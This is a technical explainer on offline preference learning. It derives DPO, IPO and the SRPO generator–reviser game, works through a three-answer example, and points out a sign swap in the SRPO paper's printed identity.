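# Generator and reviser games in offline preference learning, and how they become supervised losses

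## What is offline preference learning, and what do its usual losses learn?

Offline preference learning fine-tunes a language model on a fixed set of human choices. Each example has a prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a person preferred. Developers use such data because people can usually pick the better of two summaries more easily than they can write an excellent one. The standard methods turn the labeled pairs into a supervised loss, a number computed from the data that training minimizes. Other methods start from a game between two models. *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (SRPO; Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game in which a generator writes an answer and a reviser tries to write a better one, and argues that this game also reduces to a supervised loss. The main steps of the reduction come from two older losses, Direct Preference Optimization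 (DPO) and Identity Preference Optimization (IPO).

A prompt x might ask for a one-sentence summary of a student's post about a flatmate. Answer y is "A student has problems with a flatmate." Answer y' is "A student asks whether to tell the landlord that a flatmate has stopped paying rent." If 80% of raters would choose y', the preference probability p(y' ≻ y|x) is 0.8. The dataset usually contains one rater's choice rather than this probability, and a randomly chosen rater would pick y' 80% of the time.

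A policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. Offline preference learning involves two fixed policies besides the one being trained. The behaviour policy μ produced the answers in the dataset, and the standard theory assumes that it produced both answers in each pair independently. It may be an older model or a mixture of several, and the people doing the training often have its answers but can't compute its probabilities. The reference policy πref is the model the trained policy should stay close to, typically the model before preference training. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained policy π has moved from πref. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same.

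In offline training, the set of answer pairs is fixed. The model writes no new answers, and the training program only computes the probabilities the model gives to answers already in the set. In online training, the model keeps writing answers and a person or another model scores them, so the data change as the model changes. Classic reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is online. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores each answer, to the marked pairs. They then have the language model write answers and use reinforcement learning to push it towards high scores.

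That pipeline takes a lot of compute because it involves training several language models and sampling from one of them throughout, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). However, *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that online methods like this one generally beat offline ones at the same KL distance from the starting model, and reach higher peak performance. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the offline-trained policies in that comparison were better at telling which of two answers people prefer but worse at writing good ones, and larger models did not close the gap. Offline methods are appealing because they take little compute and are simple to run.

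### The best policy under a KL penalty

DPO, IPO and SRPO all rest on one calculation. Fix a prompt and leave x out of the notation. Suppose that every answer y has a known score s(y), and look for the policy that maximises the expected score minus β times the KL divergence:

Σ π(y) s(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/πref(y)),

where both sums run over all answers and β > 0 sets the price of leaving the reference. Define a normalising constant Z and a candidate policy π⋆:

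Z = Σ πref(y) exp(s(y)/β),

π⋆(y) = πref(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z.

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms of the second line and rearranging gives the score in terms of the policy:

s(y) = β log(π⋆(y)/πref(y)) + β log Z.

Put this expression for s(y) back into the objective. The πref terms cancel, and what remains is

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π⋆).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π⋆. So π⋆ is the unique best policy, and the objective's maximum value is β log Z.

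For example, suppose two answers have scores 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each probability one half, and β = 1. Then Z is about 1.86, the best policy gives the first answer probability 0.73, and the value is log 1.86, or about 0.62. With β = 0.1, the first answer's probability rises above 0.999 and the value is about 0.93. The value always lies between the reference policy's average score (here 0.5) and the highest available score (here 1), and it approaches the highest score as β shrinks. DPO and IPO need only the best policy from this result, while the generator–reviser game also needs the value.

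Z is the obstacle because it sums over every possible answer, and for text that set is enormous. Even estimating Z takes a lot of computation, so much of the design of these methods goes into eliminating it.

### DPO

DPO removes Z with the help of the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about paired comparisons. It gives each answer one score r(x, y) and makes the preference probability depend only on the difference:

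p(y' ≻ y|x) = σ(r(x, y') − r(x, y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

A gap of 0 means raters split evenly, a gap of 1 means 73% choose the higher-scored answer, and a gap of 2 means 88% do.

Rafailov and colleagues start from the second stage of RLHF, where the score to maximise is r. By the calculation above, r(x, y) equals β log(π⋆(y|x)/πref(y|x)) plus β log Z(x). Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so they share the same Z(x), and the subtraction inside Bradley–Terry cancels it. The preference probability then depends only on the best policy and the reference. Write y⁺ for the preferred answer in a pair and y⁻ for the rejected one. Choosing the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable means minimising

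L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x)/πref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/πref(y⁻|x)) ) ],

where E averages over the dataset. No separate reward model remains. The quantity β log(π/πref) does its job, and for that reason the paper calls the language model "secretly a reward model". Each gradient step raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with more weight on pairs that the current policy ranks the wrong way round.

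DPO drops the reward network but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can make the KL penalty ineffective. If one answer wins every recorded comparison against another, only an infinite score gap fits the data, and the fitted policy gives the loser probability zero whatever the value of β, the penalty's weight. Such one-sided data are common. When the true preference is 0.8 and the data hold three comparisons of a pair, the favourite wins all three about half the time, and when each pair appears only once, one answer necessarily wins every comparison. In practice, developers stop training before the probabilities become so extreme, but then the stopping time, rather than β, limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

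### IPO

Azar and colleagues proposed replacing the unbounded score with a bounded one. IPO scores an answer by its chance of beating a random answer from the behaviour policy:

p(y ≻ μ|x) = the average of p(y ≻ y'|x) over y' ∼ μ(·|x).

IPO maximises the average of this score, p(y ≻ μ|x), under π, minus β KL(π ‖ πref). The general solution gives a best policy proportional to πref(y|x) exp(p(y ≻ μ|x)/β). IPO does not assume a score model of preferences. In the two-answer case where the first always wins, with μ and πref uniform, the scores are 3/4 and 1/4. The first answer gets probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. DPO gives it probability 1 at every β.

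Fitting this policy to data takes one more idea. Write a(y) for log(π(y|x)/πref(y|x)). At the optimum, any two answers satisfy

a(y) − a(y') = (p(y ≻ μ|x) − p(y' ≻ μ|x))/β,

since Z cancels again in the difference. A squared loss could enforce this equation on every pair, except that nobody knows the right-hand side. The dataset gives one vote between y and y', and the formula needs each answer's average record against all of μ. Azar and colleagues proved that the single vote will do. Let I equal 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 otherwise, and replace the right-hand side with I/β. Expanding the squares, the two losses can differ in a way that matters to π only through the product of the gap a(y) − a(y') with the target. Averaged over pairs, that product comes to the same in both cases, namely the average of a(y)(2p(y ≻ μ|x) − 1), divided by β. The proof uses the independence of the two draws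 from μ and the fact that an answer drawn from μ beats another such draw half the time on average. So the two losses differ by a constant and have the same minimiser.

Each marked pair counts twice, once in each order, with targets 1/β and 0. Merging the two squares puts the target halfway between:

L_IPO(π) = E[ ( log(π(y⁺|x)/πref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/πref(y⁻|x)) − 1/(2β) )² ].

Some papers multiply the inside of the square by β, which makes the target 1/2 and leaves the minimiser unchanged. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between a preferred and a rejected answer grows, while IPO's loss sets a finite target for the gap and penalises overshooting it. The minimiser is unique if μ and πref give positive probability to the same answers. If an answer never appears in the data, the loss does not determine its probability, so infinitely many policies reach the same minimum.

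### How the behaviour policy enters the solution

IPO depends on μ because μ supplies the opponents. Suppose that one answer almost always beats a certain poor answer and loses narrowly to everything else. It scores well if the poor answer is common in the data and badly if it is rare, even though raters' preferences are the same in both cases. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any fixed μ there are preferences under which IPO, starting from a uniform reference, fails to put a Condorcet winner on top. A Condorcet winner is an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others, but its narrow wins can add up to less than another answer's few lopsided ones. The paper also shows that if the answers have a single order and preferences get stronger the further apart two answers stand in it, as under Bradley–Terry, then IPO respects that order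 for every μ, although the sizes of the probability gaps still change with μ.

Under Bradley–Terry, with unlimited data and full coverage of the answers, DPO's solution does not depend on μ. The SRPO paper is a little misleading about this. Choi and colleagues write the IPO and DPO solutions in one formula, which scores an answer by averaging p(y ≻ y'|x) over μ for IPO, and its log-odds over μ for DPO. The DPO version comes from Azar and colleagues, who derived it under Bradley–Terry, where the log-odds are r(x, y) − r(x, y'). Averaging over y' therefore subtracts the same constant from every answer's score, and normalizing by Z cancels that constant.

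The dependence appears when Bradley–Terry fails. With unlimited data, Chen and colleagues show, the implicit scores r that DPO fits must satisfy, for every answer y,

average over y' ∼ μ of p(y ≻ y'|x) = average over y' ∼ μ of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')).

If Bradley–Terry holds, the true scores make the two sides equal for every pair, so the weighting doesn't matter. If it fails, no scores can match every pair, and the fit can match only the averages, weighted by μ. The right-hand side increases with r(x, y), so the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate against μ, which voting theorists call a Borda count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states this result and notes that IPO uses the same quantity as its objective. With unlimited data, DPO and IPO therefore agree on which answers to promote relative to the reference, but differ in how strongly they promote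 them.

Bradley–Terry cannot represent cyclic preferences, which can arise even when each rater is consistent. Suppose that a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under a uniform μ, every answer wins half its comparisons on average, so DPO fits equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair, although the true split is two to one. If B appears more often in the data, A gets the highest score because it beats B. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite evidence of intransitive human choices and stress the pooling of different groups of raters. They also point to the roughly 70% accuracy of Bradley–Terry reward models in practice. That figure is weaker evidence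 than it looks, because no model can predict more than 70% of individual votes on pairs where raters split 70 to 30.

Returning to RLHF with a separate reward model would not help here. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as the reward model minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on the same data and finite scores achieve the minimum.

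### Min-max objectives

One way to avoid averaging over the opponents μ supplies is to choose the opponent adversarially. A min-max objective is written "min over a of max over b of F(a, b)". One player picks a to make F small. The other sees a and picks the b that makes F largest, which is called its best response. The first player therefore judges each option by its worst case. Suppose one option gives F a value of 0 or 8, depending on b, and another gives 4 or 5. The min-max choice is the second option because its worst case is 5 rather than 8, even though the first has the lower average. In SRPO, the generator is the first player and the reviser is the second.

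The direct way to train such a pair is to hold one model fixed while updating the other for a while, then swap. With large language models, this means keeping two trainable networks, with their gradients and optimiser states, as well as the frozen reference. Both models must keep generating answers during training, and the dataset has no preference labels for these new answers, so the developer also needs a preference model or raters to judge them. Strictly, the second model should be trained to its best response again after every update to the first, which puts one full training run inside another.

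Alternating updates don't reliably converge either. Take F(a, b) = ab, whose solution is a = b = 0. If both players take small gradient steps simultaneously, a decreases in proportion to b while b increases in proportion to a, and the pair spirals away from the solution. If they take turns, the pair circles the solution without reaching it. KL penalties can damp this motion, though how much depends on β and the step size. Chen and colleagues found a related problem when a single model is repeatedly retrained by DPO on pairs that it partly wrote itself. They show that when preferences form a rock–paper–scissors cycle and the updates are aggressive enough, the policy keeps rotating around the uniform distribution, and they prove that it converges with gentler settings. Choi and colleagues describe game-theoretic training of language models as "often challenging and difficult to scale up", and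 they aim to replace it with a regression on a fixed set of pairs.

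## What game do the generator and the reviser play?

In one round of the SRPO game, the generator π writes an answer y to a prompt x. The reviser π† reads both and writes a new answer y'. The basic payoff is p(y' ≻ y|x), the share of raters who prefer the revision to the draft. Training pushes the reviser to raise this payoff and the generator to lower it. Suppose the generator writes "A student has problems with a flatmate" and the reviser replies with the fuller summary about the unpaid rent, for a payoff of 0.8. The generator would have done better to write the fuller summary itself, because the reviser would then have had less to improve.

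Choi and colleagues write the objective for a prompt x as

J*(x) = min over π, max over π† of E[ p(y' ≻ y|x) − β KL(π†‖πref | y, x) + β KL(π‖πref | x) ],

where E averages over drafts y ∼ π(·|x) and revisions y' ∼ π†(·|y, x). The symbol πref stands for two distributions here. The generator's reference πref(y|x) gives the probability of an answer to the prompt alone, and the reviser's reference πref(y'|y, x) gives the probability of an answer when the draft is also in view. In practice one language model supplies both, with the draft added to its prompt when it acts as the reviser.

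The reviser maximises the bracket, so the minus sign on its KL term penalises it for moving away from its reference. Moving away helps the reviser only if the gain in preference exceeds this penalty. The generator minimises the same bracket, so the plus sign makes KL(π‖πref | x) a penalty for the generator. The reviser can't affect the generator's penalty, but the generator affects the reviser's because E averages the reviser's divergence over the generator's drafts. So a draft can do well either because few answers beat it or because the reviser's reference almost never produces the answers that do.

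Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, study the same game but call the generator the Leader and the reviser the Follower. The Leader maximises p(y ≻ y'|x), which equals 1 − p(y' ≻ y|x), and each player may have its own penalty weight. The reviser reads the generator's answer before replying. In a textbook Stackelberg game the leader also commits first, but the follower knows only the probabilities with which the leader chooses. Because the reviser sees the answer itself, the generator gains nothing by choosing at random, like a player who has to show a hand first at rock–paper–scissors. Pásztor and colleagues show that without KL penalties the game always has a solution in which both policies are deterministic. With β > 0, the solutions spread probability over many answers, but only because the penalties keep the policies near their references.

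The generator and reviser are used in the same order as they play the game. Cohere, where most of the SRPO work was done, used the method in training its Command A model. The technical report, *Command A* (2025), describes generating a first completion with π and then refining it several times in sequence with π†.

### Why train a reviser?

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If a summary opens with a wrong claim about who owes the rent, the rest tends to build on that claim, and the model has no step for going back. Researchers call this exposure bias, and Choi and colleagues give it as their first reason for learning revision. A reviser starts a new answer with the whole draft in its prompt.

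Choi and colleagues have two objections to the obvious way of training a reviser, which is supervised fine-tuning on triples of a prompt, a faulty answer and a corrected answer. First, such triples are expensive to produce, and the standard fine-tuning datasets don't contain them. Second, the model may learn to write the correction from the prompt alone, without using the draft, or may learn one fixed pattern of editing. Preference datasets already exist, and each pair links a worse answer to a better one for the same prompt.

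They also argue that learning to improve an answer is a more natural task than learning the best answer, which is unlikely to be in the dataset when language models of limited quality wrote the data. This is plausible, but they don't prove that revision takes less data to learn.

Asking a model to improve its answer takes less work than training it in these games, but it often fails. Pásztor and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. When they trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning and then told it to improve its own answers, a preference model favoured the revisions only 40% of the time. When they trained it as both Leader and Follower, the figure was 61%. The same preference model had supplied the training signal, so the 61% may overstate the trained reviser's ability. That bias is less likely to explain the 40%, because the reinforcement-learning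 model had trained on the same signal.

### The reviser's best response

To solve the game, fix a draft y and look at the reviser's choice. It maximises

Σ π†(y'|y, x) p(y' ≻ y|x) − β KL(π†‖πref | y, x),

where the sum runs over all revisions y'. This is the KL-penalised problem behind DPO and IPO, with the score s(y') equal to p(y' ≻ y|x). The solution from that calculation carries over directly:

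π†*(y'|y, x) = πref(y'|y, x) exp(p(y' ≻ y|x)/β) / Z(y, x),

Z(y, x) = Σ πref(y'|y, x) exp(p(y' ≻ y|x)/β).

The most the reviser can get from this draft, after paying its penalty, is β log Z(y, x).

The generator's policy π does not appear in these formulas. The reviser faces a separate problem for each draft, and π only determines how often each problem comes up. Changing π changes the reviser's average payoff but not its best reply to any particular draft, so one reviser policy, π†*, is best against every generator. In most two-player games, the best response changes whenever the opponent's policy does, which is why alternating updates can cycle without converging. Here, a reviser that had to commit to π†* before seeing π would lose nothing, so swapping the min and the max gives the same value.

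In the exact solution, the reviser π†* is optimal for each draft separately. Training it against a non-adversarial generator that gave every possible answer some probability would produce the same reviser, so the adversarial part of the game shapes only the generator. Choi and colleagues write that the min-max form makes revision effective for all policies close to πref because it optimises the reviser for the worst case, but the exact reviser would be just as effective without worst-case training. This argument assumes that the reviser can choose its distribution for each draft independently. A real network shares its parameters across all drafts, so improving its revisions of some drafts may worsen its revisions of others, and then the mix of drafts in training matters.

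Choi and colleagues criticise a concurrent method that rewards only the quality of the final answer, because the model can then ignore its draft. Their own objective only partly avoids this problem. Under Bradley–Terry, p(y' ≻ y|x) increases with the score of y' whatever y is, so the possible revisions rank in the same order for every draft. As β shrinks, the reviser writes the highest-scored answer regardless of the draft. The draft can matter more if the reviser's reference favours answers that resemble it, as a language model shown an example usually does. It can also matter more if the preferences depart from Bradley–Terry, since the answer most likely to beat one draft may then not be the most likely to beat another.

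### The generator's solution

Once the reviser plays its best response, each draft y costs the generator β log Z(y, x). What remains is to minimise

Σ π(y|x) β log Z(y, x) + β KL(π‖πref | x).

Minimising this is the same as maximising its negative, which is again a KL-penalised problem, now with the score s(y) = −β log Z(y, x). The exponential exp(s(y)/β) is then simply 1/Z(y, x), and so

π*(y|x) = (πref(y|x) / Z(y, x)) / Σ (πref(y''|x) / Z(y'', x)),

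where the sum runs over all answers y''. The generator starts from its reference and divides each answer's probability by the reviser's normaliser for that answer. The tidy 1/Z comes from giving both players the same β. With separate weights, as Pásztor and colleagues allow, Z has an exponent equal to the reviser's weight divided by the generator's. They prove that the solution is unique when both weights are positive and the reference policy gives every answer positive probability.

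Unlike the Z(x) that cancels in DPO, Z(y, x) varies with the draft and contains all the information that distinguishes good drafts from bad ones.

It also has a direct interpretation. By convention p(y ≻ y|x) = 1/2, since a rater shown two copies of an answer can only pick at random. Put y' = y into the reviser's formula, and the probability that the reviser repeats the draft unchanged is

π†*(y|y, x) = πref(y|y, x) exp(1/(2β)) / Z(y, x).

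The exponential is the same for every draft, so 1/Z(y, x) is proportional to the trained reviser's probability of leaving y unchanged divided by its reference's probability of doing so. The generator raises the probability of answers that the reviser tends to leave unchanged. Choi and colleagues use this form of the solution to derive their supervised loss.

### An example with three answers

Choi and colleagues illustrate the method with three answers, y0, y1 and y2, and no prompt. Raters prefer y0 to y1 with probability 0.99, y0 to y2 with probability 0.30, and y1 to y2 with probability 0.25. So y2 beats both others and is the Condorcet winner. With both references uniform and β = 1, the formulas give the following solution.

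| Draft y | Chance that y0, y1, y2 beats it | Z(y) | Generator π*(y) | Reviser's probabilities for y0, y1, y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y0 | 0.50, 0.01, 0.70 | 1.558 | 0.355 | 0.353, 0.216, 0.431 |
| y1 | 0.99, 0.50, 0.75 | 2.152 | 0.257 | 0.417, 0.255, 0.328 |
| y2 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.428 | 0.388 | 0.315, 0.300, 0.385 |

For example, Z for the draft y0 is the average of exp(0.5), exp(0.01) and exp(0.7), or (1.649 + 1.010 + 2.014)/3 = 1.558. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives the reviser's probabilities in that row. The values of 1/Z for the three drafts are 0.642, 0.465 and 0.701, and dividing each by their total of 1.807 gives the generator's column. The reviser repeats the three drafts with probabilities 0.353, 0.255 and 0.385, which are proportional to the generator's probabilities.

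The reviser most often turns y1 into y0, not the Condorcet winner y2, because y0 beats y1 with probability 0.99 and y2 beats y1 with probability only 0.75. A second revision would then most often turn y0 into y2. Bradley–Terry can't produce these preferences, because y2 also beats y0 with probability 0.70, and under Bradley–Terry y2 would then have to beat y1 with probability above 0.99.

A revision can also be worse than its draft. Given y2, the reviser repeats it only 38% of the time, and on average raters would prefer the revision to y2 only 36% of the time. Always copying y2 would raise that to 50%, but it would move the reviser far from its uniform reference and incur a KL penalty of 1.10. Averaged over the generator's drafts, the revision beats the draft 51% of the time. At β = 0.1 that average is 49%, so the revisions are slightly worse than the drafts even though both policies solve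 the game exactly. The objective rewards improvement net of the penalty, so it doesn't guarantee that a revised answer beats its draft. A reference that tended to keep good drafts would help here, but a uniform reference can't favor them.

The table also shows an error in Pásztor and colleagues' proof. They score each of the Leader's answers by the preference it gets against the Follower's best response, but leave out the Follower's KL cost, which their objective includes. With that score, the generator's probabilities would be 0.349, 0.257 and 0.393 instead of 0.355, 0.257 and 0.388. The error is small here, and the solution is still unique because any fixed set of scores leads to one policy, but the score should include the cost, as β log Z does.

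### What happens when β is small or large

At β = 1, the generator's solution stays close to uniform. Preference probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so Z lies between 1 and e, and the game can't change the ratio between two answers' probabilities by more than a factor of about 2.7. A decisive policy requires a much smaller β. Choi and colleagues set it to 0.01 in their summarisation experiments.

As β goes to 0, the largest exponential in Z(y, x) overwhelms the others, and β log Z(y, x) approaches

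M(y) = the largest value of p(y' ≻ y|x) over all answers y' that the reviser's reference can write.

The generator's own penalty fades at the same time, so it settles on the answer with the smallest M, the one whose strongest rival beats it least often. Voting theorists call this rule minimax. M(y) is never below 1/2, as long as the reference gives the draft nonzero probability. A Condorcet winner has M(y) = 1/2, because every other answer beats it less than half the time. Every other answer loses to the Condorcet winner and so has M(y) above 1/2. The generator therefore finds the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the example, M is 0.70 for y0, 0.99 for y1 and 0.50 for y2, and at β = 0.1 the generator already gives y2 a probability of 0.867.

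The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that a majority cycle leaves no Condorcet winner, but the rule can still pick an answer. Suppose 40% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then C beats A 60% of the time, A beats B 65% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time. The generator writes A because A loses least often to its strongest rival. If the three groups were equal in size, the answers would tie.

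How small β must be depends on how rarely the reviser's reference model writes the strong rivals. Suppose the answers that beat y at least 90% of the time have a combined reference probability of one in a million. Keeping only those answers in the sum for Z shows that β log Z(y, x) is at least 0.9 − 13.8β. At β = 0.01 this bound is 0.76, so the generator is penalized heavily for writing y. At β = 1 the same rivals add less than three millionths to Z and barely change the generator's solution. This hardly matters with three answers and a uniform reference, but it could matter a lot with text, because the strongest possible reply to a draft may be one the reference model would almost never write.

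For large β, the exponentials in Z are all close to 1, and expanding them gives

β log Z(y, x) ≈ average of p(y' ≻ y|x) + (variance of p(y' ≻ y|x)) / (2β),

with y' drawn from the reviser's reference in both places. The variance term vanishes as β grows. What is left is the average rate at which y loses, which is 1 minus the average rate at which it wins, and the 1 cancels when the probabilities are normalised. The generator's solution becomes

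π*(y|x) ∝ πref(y|x) exp( (average of p(y ≻ y'|x) over y' ∼ πref(·|y, x)) / β ).

This is IPO's solution with the reviser's reference in place of the behaviour policy μ. (Chen and colleagues write IPO's solution with β multiplying the preferences instead of dividing them, so their β is the inverse of this one.) Both policies approach πref as β grows, and the logarithms of their probability ratios match up to terms of order 1/β². If the reviser's reference depends on the draft, each answer is compared with its own set of opponents, whereas IPO compares every answer with the same set.

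In the example, with μ uniform for IPO, the two solutions compare as follows.

| β | SRPO generator (y0, y1, y2) | IPO (y0, y1, y2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.355, 0.257, 0.388 | 0.362, 0.257, 0.382 |
| 0.1 | 0.126, 0.007, 0.867 | 0.365, 0.012, 0.623 |
| 0.01 | 0.000, 0.000, 1.000 | 0.005, 0.000, 0.995 |

They nearly coincide at β = 1 and agree to within 0.0001 at β = 10. As β falls, SRPO moves to y2 faster than IPO because it increasingly compares responses by their worst defeats, where y2 leads y0 by 0.20. IPO compares them by their average win rates, where y2 leads by only 0.05.

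Both methods rank the three answers in the same order here, but that depends on the uniform reference. Suppose the reviser's reference instead gives y1 a probability of 0.7 and the other two 0.15 each, whatever the draft, with everything else unchanged. At β = 1 the generator now ranks y0 first, with 0.384 against 0.358 for y2, because y1 is the most common opponent and y0 beats it almost every time. At β = 0.1 the order is right again, with 0.840 for y2. SRPO's generator can therefore rank another answer above a Condorcet winner, as IPO's policy can, but because of the reviser's reference rather than μ. The Condorcet winner returns to first place once β is small enough for the strongest rival to outweigh the most common one.

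## How does the game turn into a supervised loss?

Both solutions of the game contain Z(y, x), a sum over every possible revision of a draft, which nobody can compute for text. Choi and colleagues rearrange the formulas to express the preference probabilities in terms of the policies, and Z cancels. The resulting equations relate raters' choices to the log-probabilities of recorded answers, so a training program can fit them by least squares.

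The derivation is easier to follow with some shorthand. Leave out the prompt x, and write a(y) for log(π(y)/πref(y)), as in the discussion of IPO. For the reviser, write

b(y'|y) = log(π†(y'|y)/πref(y'|y)).

A positive a or b means the policy gives the answer more probability than its reference does. A star marks the values at the game's solution.

### Removing Z from the reviser's solution

The reviser's best response is π†*(y'|y) = πref(y'|y) exp(p(y' ≻ y)/β) / Z(y). Dividing by the reference, taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

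p(y' ≻ y) = β b*(y'|y) + β log Z(y).

The normaliser depends on the draft y but not on the revision y', so it cancels between any two revisions of the same draft. Comparing two arbitrary revisions would require raters' votes on both of them against that draft, and a dataset of separate pairs usually has a vote on only one. Choi and colleagues therefore use the draft itself as the other revision. Its preference probability needs no votes, because p(y ≻ y) = 1/2 by convention:

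1/2 = β b*(y|y) + β log Z(y).

Subtracting this from the previous equation leaves the reviser identity:

p(y' ≻ y) − 1/2 = β [ b*(y'|y) − b*(y|y) ].

The left side is the probability that raters prefer y' to y, minus 1/2. The right side compares the reviser's probability of changing y to y' with its probability of returning y unchanged, each relative to the reference. In the three-answer example at β = 1, the reviser changes y1 to y0 with probability 0.417 and repeats y1 with probability 0.255. The reference probabilities are uniform and cancel, so the right side is log(0.417/0.255), or about 0.49. Adding 1/2 recovers p(y0 ≻ y1) = 0.99.

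Rearranging the equation for the unchanged draft gives log Z(y) = 1/(2β) − b*(y|y), so one probability from a trained reviser can replace a sum over all possible texts.

### Bringing in the generator

The reviser identity doesn't contain the generator, so fitting it trains only the reviser. The generator enters through its own solution, π*(y) = πref(y) / (C Z(y)), where C is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

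log Z(y) = −a*(y) − log C.

At the solution, then, the generator's log-ratio contains the reviser's normaliser, up to a constant that is the same for every draft. Put this into the first equation for p(y' ≻ y), and then write the same equation with the two answers exchanged:

p(y' ≻ y) = β [ b*(y'|y) − a*(y) − log C ],

p(y ≻ y') = β [ b*(y|y') − a*(y') − log C ].

Subtracting the second line from the first removes C. Because p(y ≻ y') = 1 − p(y' ≻ y), the left side becomes 2p(y' ≻ y) − 1, and the result is the joint identity:

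2p(y' ≻ y) − 1 = β [ (b*(y'|y) + a*(y')) − (b*(y|y') + a*(y)) ].

If raters prefer y' to y, the terms for y' must be larger than the terms for y. This can happen because the reviser is more likely to turn y into y' than y' into y, because the generator gives y' a higher probability than y, or both.

We can derive the same equation in fewer steps. The two expressions for log Z imply that a*(y') − a*(y) = b*(y'|y') − b*(y|y), so the generator favours y' over y as much as the reviser favours keeping y' over keeping y. We write the reviser identity for both orders of the pair, subtract one from the other, and replace the "keep" terms b*(y'|y') and b*(y|y) with the generator's terms a*(y') and a*(y).

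The derivation also works if the players have different penalty weights, as in the version of the game that Pásztor and colleagues study. The reviser's weight then multiplies the two b terms, and the generator's weight multiplies the two a terms.

### A swap in the printed equations

The joint identity above differs from equation 14 of the ICLR paper, where Choi and colleagues have a(y) and a(y') exchanged. The same swap appears in the loss built on it (equation 4) and in a later revision of their preprint. The two equations just before equation 14 are correct, and subtracting them gives the version above. The first preprint, Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues' *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimiziation* [sic] (2024), also has the correct signs. It writes the generator's terms with minus signs, and someone seems to have later changed these to pluses without exchanging the answers.

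The three-answer example confirms that the version without the swapped a terms is right. For y' = y0 and y = y1 at β = 1, the b terms contribute 0.657 and the a terms 0.323. Their sum is 0.98, the correct value (2 × 0.99 − 1). With the a terms swapped, the sum is only 0.33, and the equation gives p(y0 ≻ y1) = 0.67 instead of 0.99.

Implementing the printed population loss would produce a bad generator. When the reviser is at its solution, the swapped equation holds exactly when the generator's probabilities are proportional to πref(y) Z(y) instead of πref(y)/Z(y). The generator would then give more weight to the drafts that leave the reviser the most to gain. In the example, it would give y0, y1 and y2 probabilities of 0.303, 0.419 and 0.278, so the most likely answer would be y1, which loses to both others. The loss would still fall to its minimum, so the mistake wouldn't show in the training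 curve.

The paper's training loss (equation 16) has the terms in the right places. Its small simulation with these three answers also ends with y2 on top when all three are equally common in the data, which fits the correct signs. So the swap is most likely a typesetting error rather than a flaw in the method.

### From identities to squared losses

The next step is to treat each identity as a regression equation. For each pair of answers, the policies' log-ratios give a predicted preference probability, and the loss is the squared gap between this prediction and the true one. Averaging over pairs y, y' drawn from the behaviour policy μ gives

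L†(π†) = E[ ( p(y' ≻ y) − 1/2 − β [ b(y'|y) − b(y|y) ] )² ],

L(π, π†) = E[ ( p(y' ≻ y) − 1/2 − (β/2) [ b(y'|y) + a(y') − b(y|y') − a(y) ] )² ].

The first is the reviser-only loss and the second is the joint loss. π and π† have no stars here because they now denote the policies in training. Both losses are zero at the game's solution. Whether they are also zero elsewhere depends on the data and on how the losses are combined.

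Choi and colleagues add them with a combination weight α between 0 and 1:

Lα = (1 − α) L + α L†.

One passage of the ICLR paper swaps α and 1 − α, but the paper's theorem and training loss both use the weights as shown here.

Both policies are now trained to minimise the same loss, so the problem is no longer min-max, and updating one policy can't start the cycling around the solution that occurs in alternating training. Chen and colleagues point out that IPO's loss is a quadratic function of the policy's log-ratios and therefore convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. With finitely many answers and a freely adjustable probability for each, SRPO's combined loss is also convex after a change of variables that absorbs the reviser's normalising constants into the generator's scores. Neither loss is guaranteed to be convex in a neural network's weights, which enter it in a more complicated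 way.

### Why one vote is enough

The losses contain p(y' ≻ y), and the dataset usually has a single vote. Let I be 1 if the rater chose y' and 0 if the rater chose y, and let f be the prediction that the policies make for this pair. The average of I is p. Writing I − f as (I − p) + (p − f) and expanding the square gives

E[(I − f)²] = (p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The cross term vanishes because I − p averages to zero. The remaining term, p(1 − p), measures how much raters disagree and does not depend on the policies. Replacing p with I therefore raises the loss by a constant and does not change its minimiser. For example, if 80% of raters prefer y', a prediction of 0.8 has an average squared error of 0.16 against individual votes, and a prediction of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25. The difference, 0.09, is the squared distance between 0.5 and 0.8.

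Squared error is smallest at the mean vote, whereas absolute error is smallest at the median, which would make 1 the best prediction for a pair that splits 80 to 20. The equality is also about averages over many votes. A model that can memorise a dataset with one vote per pair can fit the individual votes, and only what it learns across similar prompts pulls its predictions back towards the underlying probabilities.

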